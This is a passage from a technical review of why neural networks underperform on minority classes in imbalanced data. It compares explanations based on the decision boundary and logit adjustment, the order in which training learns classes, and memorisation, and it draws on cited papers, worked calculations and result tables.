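Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is old. With two classes, it amounts to moving the threshold, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also notes. The classifier predicts the minority class whenever that class's probability exceeds its prior, here 1%, instead of 50%. The correction also extends to imbalanced test sets. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* shows that the right amount to add to the logit of class $c$ is $\log(\hat{\pi}_c/\pi_c)$, where $\hat{\pi}_c$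 is the class's prior at test time.

Menon and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial problem with a known best answer. They drew samples from two round clouds centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5% of the samples in the first. The best boundary for the balanced error runs through the origin, halfway between the clouds. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the 95:5 mix moves the boundary with the lowest overall error 1.04 units towards the minority cloud, to only 0.37 units from that cloud's centre.

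| | Best boundary for the 95:5 mix | Boundary halfway between the clouds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority recall | 64.5% | 92.1% |
| Majority recall | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.9% | 92.1% |
| Plain accuracy on the 95:5 mix | 97.6% | 92.1% |

Both classifiers use the exact distributions of the two clouds. The first misclassifies more than a third of the minority samples, but not because it learned anything badly, and it is more accurate overall if the test data have the same class mix as the training data. Its boundary is in the wrong place only if the test weights the classes equally.

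### Putting the prior into the training loss

One can also build the correction into training. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, start from the probabilities wanted on the balanced test set and let the ordinary softmax of the logits represent them. Bayes' rule then fixes the probabilities that the same logits imply for the imbalanced training set. If class $i$ has $n_i$ training samples, each exponential gains a factor of $n_i$. Training uses these second probabilities in the cross-entropy, and the result is the Balanced Softmax loss:

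$$L = -\log \frac{n_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_{i} n_i\, e^{z_i}}$$

The class counts supply the prior during training, so the logits $z$ don't have to contain it. At test time the network predicts from $z$ alone.

If there are 99 majority samples for every minority sample and a network gives both classes equal logits, its ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.69 on every sample. Under Balanced Softmax, its loss is 4.61 on a minority sample and 0.01 on a majority sample. The minority logit must exceed the majority logit by 4.6 for the loss on a minority sample to fall to 0.69. Balanced Softmax therefore trains the network to put a wide margin between a minority class and a much larger class, but adds no margin between classes of the same size.

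Menon and colleagues arrived at the same loss, with an added coefficient $\tau$ that multiplies the log prior. They also showed how it relates to correcting a network after training. Minimising the loss over $z$ is the same as training an ordinary classifier with logits $z_y + \log \pi_y$ and then subtracting the log prior. If training has a single best solution, as it does when only the last layer is trained, the two methods should give the same classifier. In a deep network they can produce different classifiers, because the loss also affects the features the network learns.

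Using both corrections at once would remove the prior twice. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined Balanced Softmax with class-balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often. Near the end of training, the combination weights each sample by roughly $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training samples in its class. At an imbalance ratio of 100, each sample in the smallest class would count about 10,000 times as much as one in the largest, which can make the classifier favour the minority classes.

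### Where the bias sits in a trained network

The logit for class $i$ is $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, so the last layer can favor large classes through the offsets $b_i$, which most papers call bias terms, or through the weight vectors $w_i$.

The offsets are the natural place to look. Kim, Hong and Kim, in *De-biasing Neural Networks with Estimated Offset for Class Imbalanced Learning*, assume that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The best last layer then has a closed form:

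$$w_i = \Sigma^{-1} \mu_i, \qquad b_i = \log \pi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mu_i^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \mu_i$$

The log prior is a separate term in the offset, but deleting it may not remove all of a classifier's preference for large classes. Kim and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet-LT and found that its offsets followed class size but ranged only from about −0.1 to 0.3, while the log priors of the largest and smallest classes differ by 5.5. Most of the network's preference for large classes must therefore come from outside the offsets.

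Setting the offsets to zero, as several methods do, doesn't make the classifier neutral either. It also removes the second term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_i$, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the mean features of each class and found to be clearly larger for majority classes. Because the formula subtracts this term, removing it raises the scores of majority classes more, so a classifier without offsets still favors them.

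The weight vectors seem to account for more of the preference for larger classes than the offsets do. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured the length, or norm, of each class's weight vector after ordinary training on ImageNet-LT and found that larger classes had longer vectors. When they kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer with class-balanced sampling, the norms became almost equal. They left out the offsets because these had a negligible effect on the logits, which fits the small range of offsets that Kim and colleagues observed.

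*Adjusting Decision Boundary for Class Imbalanced Learning* (Kim and Kim, 2019) explains why weight vector norms grow with class size. Each sample lengthens its own class's weight vector in proportion to $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of that class, as long as the sample's features point roughly the same way as the vector. Samples of other classes can shorten or lengthen the vector, depending on the direction of their features. A majority class has more samples of its own, so its vector is consistently lengthened far more often. In Kim and Kim's networks, the norms had no clear order early in training but were ordered by class size later.

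The effect on the boundary is a matter of geometry. Ignoring the offsets, the boundary between two classes consists of the features for which

$$\lVert w_1 \rVert \cos\theta_1 = \lVert w_2 \rVert \cos\theta_2$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles between the features and the two weight vectors. If the vectors are at right angles and equally long, the boundary lies 45 degrees from each. If the majority vector is twice as long, the boundary moves to 63 degrees from the majority vector and 27 degrees from the minority one. A minority sample then has to point much more exactly in its class's direction to be classified correctly.

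This suggests a repair that needs no retraining. Kang and colleagues divide each weight vector by its norm raised to a power $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\tau$ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 makes all the vectors equally long. As $\tau$ rises from 0, accuracy falls steeply on many-shot classes and rises steeply on few-shot classes, as expected if the boundary is moving. Kang and colleagues concluded that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features. That conclusion depends on how much accuracy such repairs recover.

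Menon and colleagues object to treating weight norms as the cause of minority classes' low accuracy. One reason is that rescaling the weights multiplies a logit, whereas removing the class prior requires adding to it. If a minority class has a negative logit and some other class has a positive one, no rescaling can put the minority class first, but a large enough addition can.

The other objection comes from an experiment in which the same network was trained on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT with two training algorithms. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the usual choice for these benchmarks, the norms closely followed class size. With Adam, the norms were unrelated to class size or even fell as it grew, yet the balanced error was about the same. Equalising the norms did not help the networks trained with Adam. Long majority vectors therefore look like one form that the preference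 for large classes can take, and networks can have that preference to about the same degree without them.

### Giving minority classes a wider margin

Other methods move the boundary for a different reason. Kim and Kim, for example, argue that it should lie closer to the majority class than to the minority class, because new minority samples scatter more widely around their class than new majority samples do. Cao and colleagues give this idea a theoretical basis in their label-distribution-aware margin (LDAM) loss.

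They begin with an upper bound on the test error of each class. Let $\gamma_j$ be the smallest margin of any training sample in class $j$, and let $C(\mathcal{F})$ measure how flexible the family of networks is. Then, with high probability and up to constant factors,

$$\text{error}_j \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}} \left( \frac{\sqrt{C(\mathcal{F})}}{\gamma_j} + \log n \right)$$

where $n$ is the total number of training samples. The bound is looser for a class with few samples, and a wider margin tightens it.

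With two classes, the margins compete. Shifting the boundary without turning it takes some margin from one class and gives the same amount to the other, so their sum stays constant. Dropping the $\log n$ term and the factor $\sqrt{C(\mathcal{F})}$, which both classes share, leaves

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

to minimise. At the best split, moving a little more margin either way changes nothing to first order, which requires $\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1} = \gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}$. Each margin should therefore be proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$.

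For classes of 5,000 and 50 images, the minority margin should be 3.16 times as wide as the majority margin, which gives the minority 76% of the total margin. This lowers the simplified bound by 21% compared with an even split. Cao and colleagues note that the bound may not be tight. With a bound that shrinks faster, the best margin would be proportional to class size to the power −1/3, and the minority margin would be 4.6 times as wide.

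The loss enforces these margins by subtracting an amount from the true class's logit during training:

$$L_{\text{LDAM}} = \log \left( 1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j - (z_y - \Delta_y)} \right), \qquad \Delta_y = C\, n_y^{-1/4}$$

Here $C$ is a constant to tune. Cao and colleagues also scale the features and the weight vectors to length 1, which removes differences in weight norm. Any improvement may therefore come partly from the scaling and not only from the margins.

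LDAM and the prior correction both favour the minority, but for different reasons. The prior correction makes up for a difference between the training and test frequencies, so it would be just as necessary with unlimited data. LDAM's margins make up for having few samples, and the bound behind them shrinks to zero as every class grows. The sizes of the corrections also differ. For an image from a 50-image class, Balanced Softmax requires an extra lead of 4.6 over a 5,000-image class and none over another 50-image class, while LDAM requires the same extra lead over every rival.

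Menon and colleagues criticise LDAM because minimising it does not lead to the lowest possible balanced error, even with unlimited data. In their two-cloud problem, the logit-adjusted loss came close to the best boundary, but a loss with LDAM's margins did not. They also point out that the theory behind LDAM applies only to two classes that the network separates perfectly in training, whereas their criticism concerns classes that overlap, so neither result refutes the other. Adding LDAM's margins to the logit-adjusted loss lowered the error on iNaturalist 2018 but raised it on ImageNet-LT.

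Ren and colleagues tried to derive Balanced Softmax from a similar margin bound and obtained almost the same loss, but with each class count appearing as $n^{1/4}$ instead of $n$. In their experiments a power of 1 worked best, and they suggest that the bound may not be tight. This result supports the prior account, which predicts a power of 1 directly. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) adds that LDAM packs the samples of a class more closely together without really widening the region that a minority class occupies among the features.

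### Where the correction falls short

Logit adjustment is exact only if the softmax outputs are the true class probabilities, and Menon and colleagues note that they often are not. A network is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the samples to which it gives a probability of 0.8 belong to the predicted class. Networks that fit their training data perfectly tend to be poorly calibrated, because they can keep lowering their loss just by making their logits larger. The resulting probabilities no longer reflect how often an ambiguous input belongs to each class.

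The coefficient $\tau$ is meant to compensate for logits that are on the wrong scale. Suppose the true log odds against the minority class are 4, so a correction of 4.6 would reverse the prediction. If the network's logits are three times too large, the gap between them is 12, and a correction of 4.6 is too small. With $\tau = 3$ the correction is 13.8, which is enough. On CIFAR-10-LT, the best value of $\tau$ lowered the balanced error by 3.5 points more than $\tau = 1$ did. But Menon and colleagues describe this $\tau$ as the best possible value, so the extra gain is probably somewhat optimistic.

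The prior a network learns may also differ from the class frequencies. The two are sure to match only at an exact minimum of the cross-entropy with no penalty on the offsets, and ordinary training usually penalises large weights and stops short of an exact minimum. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* took networks trained with ordinary softmax and averaged their predicted probabilities over their training sets. For minority classes, the average was below the class frequency by 13% on ImageNet-LT and, at an imbalance ratio of 100, by 20% on CIFAR-10-LT and 72% on CIFAR-100-LT. A 72% shortfall means the learned prior for these classes is too low by a factor of about 3.5, so subtracting the log of the true frequency would correct too little.

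*Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore divides by a prior estimated from the network's own average predictions instead of the class counts. This raised a dozen results on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018 by 0.2 to 1.7 points, most of them from methods that already corrected for imbalance. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* keeps the class counts and tunes the coefficient in the training loss. On most of the datasets, the best coefficient was not the theoretical value of 1. On Places-LT, raising it from 1.1 to 1.6 increased recall on the minority classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and reduced it on the majority classes from 35.5% to 31.2%. Overall recall peaked at a coefficient of 1.3, but was only about one point higher than at 1.1, and the choice of coefficient relied on test recall.

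Users of current methods still have to set this coefficient, which would be unnecessary if the outputs were true probabilities. *VICAL* (2026) notes that values above 1 tilt predictions towards minority classes and values below 1 tilt them towards majority classes.

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* also objects to the account itself. It argues that the problem lies in the trained network and does not depend on the test set, since minority classes have higher training error and lose more recall between training and test. The higher training error is compatible with a learned prior. In the two-cloud problem, a perfect classifier misses 35% of the minority samples on any data, including its training data, and the test mix determines only whether that loss is worth the gain on the majority class. The larger drop in recall between training and test is harder to explain this way, because a fixed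 preference for the majority should lower recall about equally on both.

The correction also requires knowing how common each class will be when the classifier is in use. A benchmark fixes these frequencies in advance, but the frequency of a disease can change from month to month. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* points out that better calibration improves the probability estimates but doesn't solve this problem.

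Finally, each class gets the same correction for every input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, give an example with a classifier that has seen many cats and few leopards:

| Image | Predicted probability of cat | Predicted probability of leopard | Cat's lead in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear photograph of a leopard | 56% | 44% | 0.24 |
| Distant, partly hidden leopard | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
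| Cat | 67% | 33% | 0.71 |

Classifying the second image correctly requires adding more than 0.85 to the leopard's logit, but adding more than 0.71 causes the cat image to be misclassified as a leopard. Wang and colleagues prove that if two inputs need conflicting corrections to the same two classes, no fixed set of per-class corrections can rank those classes correctly on both. They attribute the conflict to scarce data, which makes a rare class's scores vary from image to image as well as being too low on average.

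To measure how much this matters, they took each network's ten highest-scoring classes for an input and reordered them, first with one learned correction per class and then with an extra term that depends on the input and the competing classes. The extra term helped little on ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and iNaturalist 2018, but considerably more on several text datasets and on diagnosing rare diseases from photographs of faces. A fixed correction per class therefore seems to capture most of what reordering can achieve on the three image benchmarks. However, the learned corrections beat the log prior on most datasets, and the image networks' last layers had already been retrained on class-balanced samples.

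## The view that training learns the majority classes first

Logit adjustment corrects a network's scores and leaves its features unchanged. Another explanation is that the network learns the majority classes first. Early in training, gradient descent improves performance on the majority classes and often worsens it on the minority classes. Minority performance improves only after the network has mostly learned the majority. Minority classes might then lose accuracy because training ends before they catch up, or because the network learns them less well so late in training.

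### Why a training step can hurt the minority

In a two-class dataset with 60 majority samples for every minority sample, an untrained network that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every sample. The network can quickly lower its average loss by giving the majority class a probability of 60/61 for every input. The loss on majority samples then falls to 0.02, the loss on minority samples rises to 4.11, and the average falls to 0.08. Changing only the offsets in the last layer removes 88% of the average loss, but the network then misclassifies every minority sample.

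Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, give the general condition for this to happen. Split the total loss into the part that comes from minority samples and the part that comes from majority samples, with gradients $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\text{maj}}$. Gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(g_{\min} + g_{\text{maj}})$, which changes the minority's loss by approximately

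$$-\eta \, \lVert g_{\min} \rVert^2 \left( 1 + C \cos\alpha \right), \qquad C = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{maj}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\min} \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. The minority's loss falls only if $1 + C\cos\alpha$ is positive. Early in training, $C$ is roughly proportional to the imbalance ratio, because each gradient is a sum over the samples of its class.

| Gradient-norm ratio $C$ | Largest angle at which the minority's loss still falls |
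| --- | --- |
| 1 | 180° |
| 2 | 120° |
| 10 | 95.7° |
| 60 | 91.0° |
| 100 | 90.6° |

The same condition applies to the majority with $1/C$ in place of $C$. At a ratio of 60, the expression $1 + \cos\alpha/60$ is positive at every angle, so a small enough step always lowers the majority's loss.

Angles above 91° between the gradients of the two classes arise easily. Samples of the two classes push the same logits in opposite directions, so the inner product of their last-layer gradients is a negative multiple of $h \cdot h' + 1$, where $h$ and $h'$ are their features and the 1 comes from the offsets. In the many networks that use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, $h \cdot h'$ cannot be negative, so the two gradients always oppose each other to some degree. They oppose each other more strongly when the features of the two classes are more alike.

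Francazi and colleagues also construct a simple quadratic loss on which the condition is tight. Gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to improve every class at every step, even when the loss is convex.

### The minority initial drop and a remedy

Francazi and colleagues call the early fall in minority performance the "minority initial drop". They trained a network on a two-class dataset with an imbalance ratio of 60, using the whole training set at each step. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), majority recall rose to 1 and minority recall fell to 0. The minority gradient becomes noticeable only once the majority gradient has shrunk by a factor of about 60, so they expect the delay before this happens to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio.

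Their remedy, per-class gradient normalisation, divides each class's gradient by its own length before adding them:

$$\text{step} = -\eta \left( \frac{g_{\min}}{\lVert g_{\min} \rVert} + \frac{g_{\text{maj}}}{\lVert g_{\text{maj}} \rVert} \right)$$

Normalising the gradients sets $C$ to 1, so a small enough step lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the 60:1 experiment, the drop disappeared. After about 200 epochs, ordinary gradient descent had not yet begun to learn the minority, but the network with normalised gradients had passed the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500 epochs.

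The remedy fails with small batches. Suppose a batch holds 120 majority samples and 2 minority samples. The average gradient of the 2 minority samples is a noisy estimate of the gradient of the whole class, and normalisation stretches it to full length, noise included. Francazi and colleagues calculate how much of each normalised gradient points in the right direction. To leading order, with $\tilde n$ samples of the class in the batch, the share is

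$$1 - \frac{K}{2\tilde n}$$

where $K$ measures the noise of a single sample relative to the true gradient. If $K = 1$, the majority's share is 0.996 and the minority's is 0.75. The rest of the minority's step goes in random directions, and the drop returns.

They confirmed this explanation by scaling up the minority's part of each step to offset the lost share, which removed the drop again. That method needs the gradient over the full dataset every few steps, so it is not a practical algorithm. Filling every batch with equal numbers from each class takes much less computation and avoided the drop in all their experiments. Adding normalisation to balanced batches sometimes improved the final result further.

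This analysis depends on the ratio of gradient lengths, which class sizes determine only at the start of training. Francazi and colleagues point out that the same disparity could arise in a balanced dataset if one class were difficult for other reasons. Their argument is therefore close to gradient harmonizing, which also treats imbalance as a matter of gradient sizes. It implies that weighting by class counts is roughly the right correction early in training but possibly the wrong one later.

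### The order in which classes separate

With more than two classes, the network learns some distinctions before others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. The network learned to tell the majority digits from each other by step 40, majority digits from minority digits by step 150, and the minority digits from each other only at step 183. When they weighted each class by the inverse of its size, the network learned these distinctions more evenly, and the improvement was balanced across classes by step 70.

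They explain the order with a simplified model that treats the features of each training image as free parameters and replaces cross-entropy with a squared error. The table of correct labels then splits into independent distinctions, each with a strength (a singular value) that depends on the number of images behind it. Gradient descent learns each distinction in a time inversely proportional to its strength. At an imbalance ratio of 10, the model's predictions compare with the experiment as follows, with the slowest distinction set to 1:

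| Distinction | Predicted relative time | Observed relative time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between majority classes | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Majority from minority | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Between minority classes | 1 | 1 |

The theory predicts the order correctly but not the spacing, which is unsurprising because its model doesn't account for what the images look like. The experiment also used Adam, whereas the theory describes plain gradient descent.

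### The same pattern in 30 tabular datasets

Mustapha and colleagues tracked recall on the training data over the course of training on their 30 two-class datasets. Majority recall reached at least 99% within the first three epochs. Over the same period, the minority loss mostly rose and minority recall fell to zero. The networks began to learn the minority samples only after that. For datasets with imbalance ratios of about 10 or less, the early drop in minority recall was small.

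The exceptions suggest that the drop also depends on how well separated the classes are. The network-intrusion dataset, at a ratio of about 100, had no drop, and the network learned both classes at the same rate. Its silhouette coefficient is 0.91, on a scale from −1 for badly mixed clusters to 1 for well-separated ones. This fits the geometry above, since classes with very different features have gradients that barely oppose each other.

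A protein dataset, protein_homo, has a ratio of 111 and a more moderate silhouette coefficient of 0.56. It also showed no drop, although the network learned its minority more slowly than its majority. Mustapha and colleagues attribute the absence of a drop to the dataset's size, since it has about 1,290 minority samples. A dataset on the location of proteins in bacteria has a lower ratio of 39 but only 7 minority samples, and it did show the drop.

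Batch composition may explain this difference better than the amount of information in the samples. Mustapha and colleagues set the batch size to between 1/32 and 1/100 of each dataset. Each batch of protein_homo would then contain roughly 13 to 40 minority samples, while batches of the bacterial dataset would contain 3 to 9 samples in total, and most would have no minority samples. The network would then take long runs of steps that only lower the minority's predicted probability.

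The balanced controls are weak. They are three pairs of species from the Iris dataset, each with 100 flowers described by four measurements. The networks learned both classes equally quickly and classified every training sample correctly within 20 epochs. But Iris is small and easy, and 23 of the 30 imbalanced datasets have a lower silhouette coefficient than the hardest Iris pair. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of imbalance from that of class overlap. Balanced subsets of the same 30 datasets would have been better controls.

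### How long the minority takes to catch up

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues propose a theory of what they call bias amplification in *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025). They split the loss into a majority part $L_1$ and a much smaller minority part $L_0$, and compare the "stereotypical" predictor, which training would reach with only the majority samples, with the "representative" predictor, which it reaches with all of them. If the minority part has a gradient and curvature of at most $\tau$, and the majority part has a curvature of at least $\delta$ near its solutions, the two kinds of solution come in pairs no further apart than $4\tau/\delta$. A strong imbalance makes $\tau$ small, so a network that has ignored the minority can be very close to one that has learned it.

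They also show that lowering the total loss lowers the majority's loss everywhere outside small balls of radius $2\tau/\delta$ around the stereotypical solutions. A network with random initial weights will almost certainly start outside these balls and so begin by learning the majority.

Their simplest example has a single weight $x$, with $L_1 = x^2/2$ and $L_0 = 0.01(x - c)^2/2$. The majority loss $L_1$ is minimized at $x = 0$, and the full loss at $x = 0.0099c$. Starting from $x = -2c$ with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and about 460 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance. Nearly half of the training steps therefore cover only the last 0.5% of the path.

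In a network, the corresponding period can be long. Bachoc and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the majority part of a two-class image dataset in which the minority made up about 3%, then switched to the loss on the whole dataset. Over 30 runs, the network took 469 epochs on average to settle at the new solution, while its weights moved by only 0.6% of their total length.

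From ordinary random starts the delay was shorter. They cut one class of CIFAR-10 down to between 50 and 4,000 images, left the other nine at 5,000, and measured how many epochs training took to reach 90% accuracy on the whole training set. They then measured how many more it took to reach 90% on the minority class, and expressed the extra time as a percentage:

| Network | Parameters | 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images | 4,000 images |
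| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

With 50 images, the ResNet-18's accuracy on the minority class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. When Bachoc and colleagues raised the accuracy threshold to 99%, the extra time the network needed to learn the minority class fell from 292% to 61%, partly because the last few percent of the majority also take long to learn. They recommend larger networks and longer training. These are mostly measurements on training data, so they show when the network fits the minority samples but are weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

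The theory also assumes that the loss is curved in every direction around its solutions. This assumption is hard to meet when a network has far more parameters than samples, because some weights can usually change without affecting the predictions. Bachoc and colleagues respond that a small penalty on large weights, which is common in training, is enough to provide the curvature.

### Optimizers that shorten the delay

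If the delay comes from the way gradient descent scales its steps, a different scaling should shorten it. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, tested this with Adam, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so every token is a class, and a few are far more common than the rest.

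They give a toy calculation. Suppose each class $k$ has its own weight $w_k$ and its own loss $w_k^2/2$, and the total loss weights each class by its frequency $\pi_k$. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent leaves

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \eta \pi_k)^t \, w_k^{(0)}$$

A step size much above $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the most common class, makes training on that class unstable. At a step size of $1/\pi_1$, gradient descent fits the most common class in one step, while a class 100 times rarer needs 459 steps to lose 99% of its initial error. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so the frequency $\pi_k$ of class $k$ doesn't affect the size of the update, and all classes progress at the same speed.

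Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar result for a softmax classifier in which every class has its own separate input. With gradient descent, the loss of class $k$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$, so a class 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. With sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on class frequency. They acknowledge that the setting favours sign descent, and note that the loss of rare classes initially rises when the classifier has an offset, as in the 60:1 example above.

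They then looked for the pattern in real networks, starting with a small GPT-2 language model trained on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam progressed on all of them. In an image experiment, they added about 10,000 new classes to MNIST by copying images and stamping a barcode in the corner. The new classes had 5 images each and the original ten had about 5,000 each, so the new classes made up half of the data. Adam made progress on this rare half, but full-batch gradient descent almost stalled on it, so small batches cannot be the whole cause of the delay.

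Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, add Muon, an optimizer that rescales each layer's update as a matrix so that all its main directions have the same size. They made the car class of CIFAR-10 a minority and averaged accuracy over the first 30 iterations:

| Optimizer | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 86.04% | 92.92% |
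| AdamW (a variant of Adam) | 91.82% | 95.45% |
| Muon | 96.48% | 98.39% |

The accuracy gap between majority and minority is 6.9 points with SGD and 1.9 with Muon. After iteration 40, accuracy on both groups reached 99%, so the gaps in the table reflect only the speed of learning. The paper's theory gives an upper bound on how long training stays in the region where every step favours the majority. If the minority's pull is ten times weaker, the bound is 100 times larger for gradient descent and 10 times larger for sign descent and an idealised Muon.

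Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with step imbalance at a ratio of 20, and compared the test accuracy of Muon with that of normalised versions of gradient descent and sign descent. All three did about equally well on the majority classes, but Muon did better on the minority classes, with the largest advantage early in training. Muon also learned rare tokens in short children's stories faster than SGD and Adam. However, Adam eventually caught up with Muon on images that combined a digit with a photograph, and did better than Muon on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

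Adam shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. Mustapha and colleagues' tabular networks and Zhao and Thrampoulidis's MNIST network were all trained with Adam, and they still learned the majority first.

### Whether a delay can explain the gap that remains

If training stops before the minority classes have caught up, the delay clearly explains their poor accuracy. Language models often see their training text only once, and the GPT-2 model that Kunstner and colleagues trained with SGD showed a similar pattern on held-out text. They argue more generally that a network that cannot fit its rare training samples cannot do well on new ones. But they studied training loss, and they warn that fitting rare classes faster may also mean overfitting them.

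The gap after long training is harder for this view to explain. Mustapha and colleagues trained their networks for at least 250 epochs. By the end, the networks had perfect recall on both classes of the training data, so the delay was over, but the gap on test data remained. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that learning the minority late produces representations of it that do not generalise. Their design cannot establish this, because the classes learned late also had few samples. Separating the effect of the delay from the effect of having few samples requires removing the delay while keeping the data the same.

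Reweighting roughly removes the delay in learning minority classes. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, a network trained with reweighting learns all the distinctions between classes at about the same speed, but its logits on the training data end at the same values as without reweighting. They cite earlier experiments in which reweighting often did little for minority accuracy after long training but helped when training stopped early. If the delay caused the final accuracy gap, removing it should have closed more of the gap.

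The linear model of Vasudeva and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It has three classes with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whose samples scatter around different centres. Gradient descent learns the largest class first and an idealised Muon learns all three at the same rate, but both arrive at the same solution. At that solution, the loss is about 0.17 on the smallest class and 0.11 on the largest. The order of learning cannot explain this difference, because the difference is the same whatever the order. It comes from fitting overlapping classes in proportion to their frequency, as the decision-boundary view predicts.

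Mustapha and colleagues also retrained their networks with random oversampling, which is close to the balanced batches that Francazi and colleagues used to avoid the initial drop. Minority recall on test data generally improved, mostly with a loss of majority recall, but was still far from complete on the most imbalanced datasets. They also began stopping training after 10 epochs without improvement, so oversampling may not account for all of the change.

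Francazi and colleagues report better test results with normalised gradients and suggest two reasons. First, ordinary gradient descent converges where the two class gradients cancel, which can leave minority samples with larger gradients on average, as in the balance equation. Normalisation removes this constraint, so it changes where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. Second, they cite earlier work arguing that the initial drop itself leads the network to overfit the minority. Their 60:1 comparison also stopped at 3,500 epochs, when ordinary gradient descent may still have been catching up.

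The remaining difficulty is how long minority classes can take to catch up. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) traces the delay in two-class linear models to the offset, which places the decision boundary too close to one class and corrects slowly. Unequal class sizes added only a temporary delay. An imbalance in the number of support vectors, the training samples closest to the boundary, delayed recovery by two to three orders of magnitude. The analysis applies to the last layer of a deeper network only if the features stay fixed. Where it applies, a run of a few hundred epochs could end before the minority class catches up, making a temporary gap look permanent.

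## The view that the network memorises the few examples it has

After long training, a network usually classifies its minority training samples correctly. According to the memorisation view, it does so partly by using details that happen to identify those samples, such as a background or a camera angle. New samples of the class mostly lack these details, so the network misclassifies them.

Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*, measured how much accuracy drops from training to test samples. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) at an imbalance ratio of 100, and CelebA (faces, here of men and women with black hair) at a ratio of 20.

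| Dataset and loss | Largest class, training | Largest class, test | Smallest class, training | Smallest class, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 98.2% | 94.1% | 96.0% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 99.5% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LDAM | 98.4% | 94.1% | 100% | 72.9% |
| SVHN, cross-entropy | 99.8% | 98.1% | 100% | 61.5% |
| CelebA, cross-entropy | 99.9% | 99.1% | 94.4% | 76.2% |

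With cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 4 points for the largest class and by 34 points for the smallest. A fixed preference for common classes can't explain this difference.

### How far test features drift from training features

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that convolutional networks overfit minority classes, whereas traditional machine-learning methods often underfit them. In *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning*, they looked for the cause in the features.

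For each class, they compared the average feature vector of the training samples with that of the test samples. An average over 50 samples lies further from the true centre of a class than an average over 5,000, simply by chance. To remove this effect, they drew the same number of training samples from every class and averaged the distance over many draws:

$$\text{dis}(c) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left\lVert s_c^{(r)} - t_c \right\rVert$$

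Here $s_c^{(r)}$ is the average feature vector of the training samples in draw $r$, $t_c$ is the average over the test samples of class $c$, and $R$ is the number of draws. The distance grew as class size fell, an effect they called feature deviation. It would be small for every class if the network produced similar features for training and test images of the same class.

*Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) reports the same growth and finds that the test features of a minority class drift towards those of the majority classes that resemble it, often several at once. For example, the features of new photographs of trucks, the smallest class in CIFAR-10-LT, might drift towards those of cars, one of the largest.

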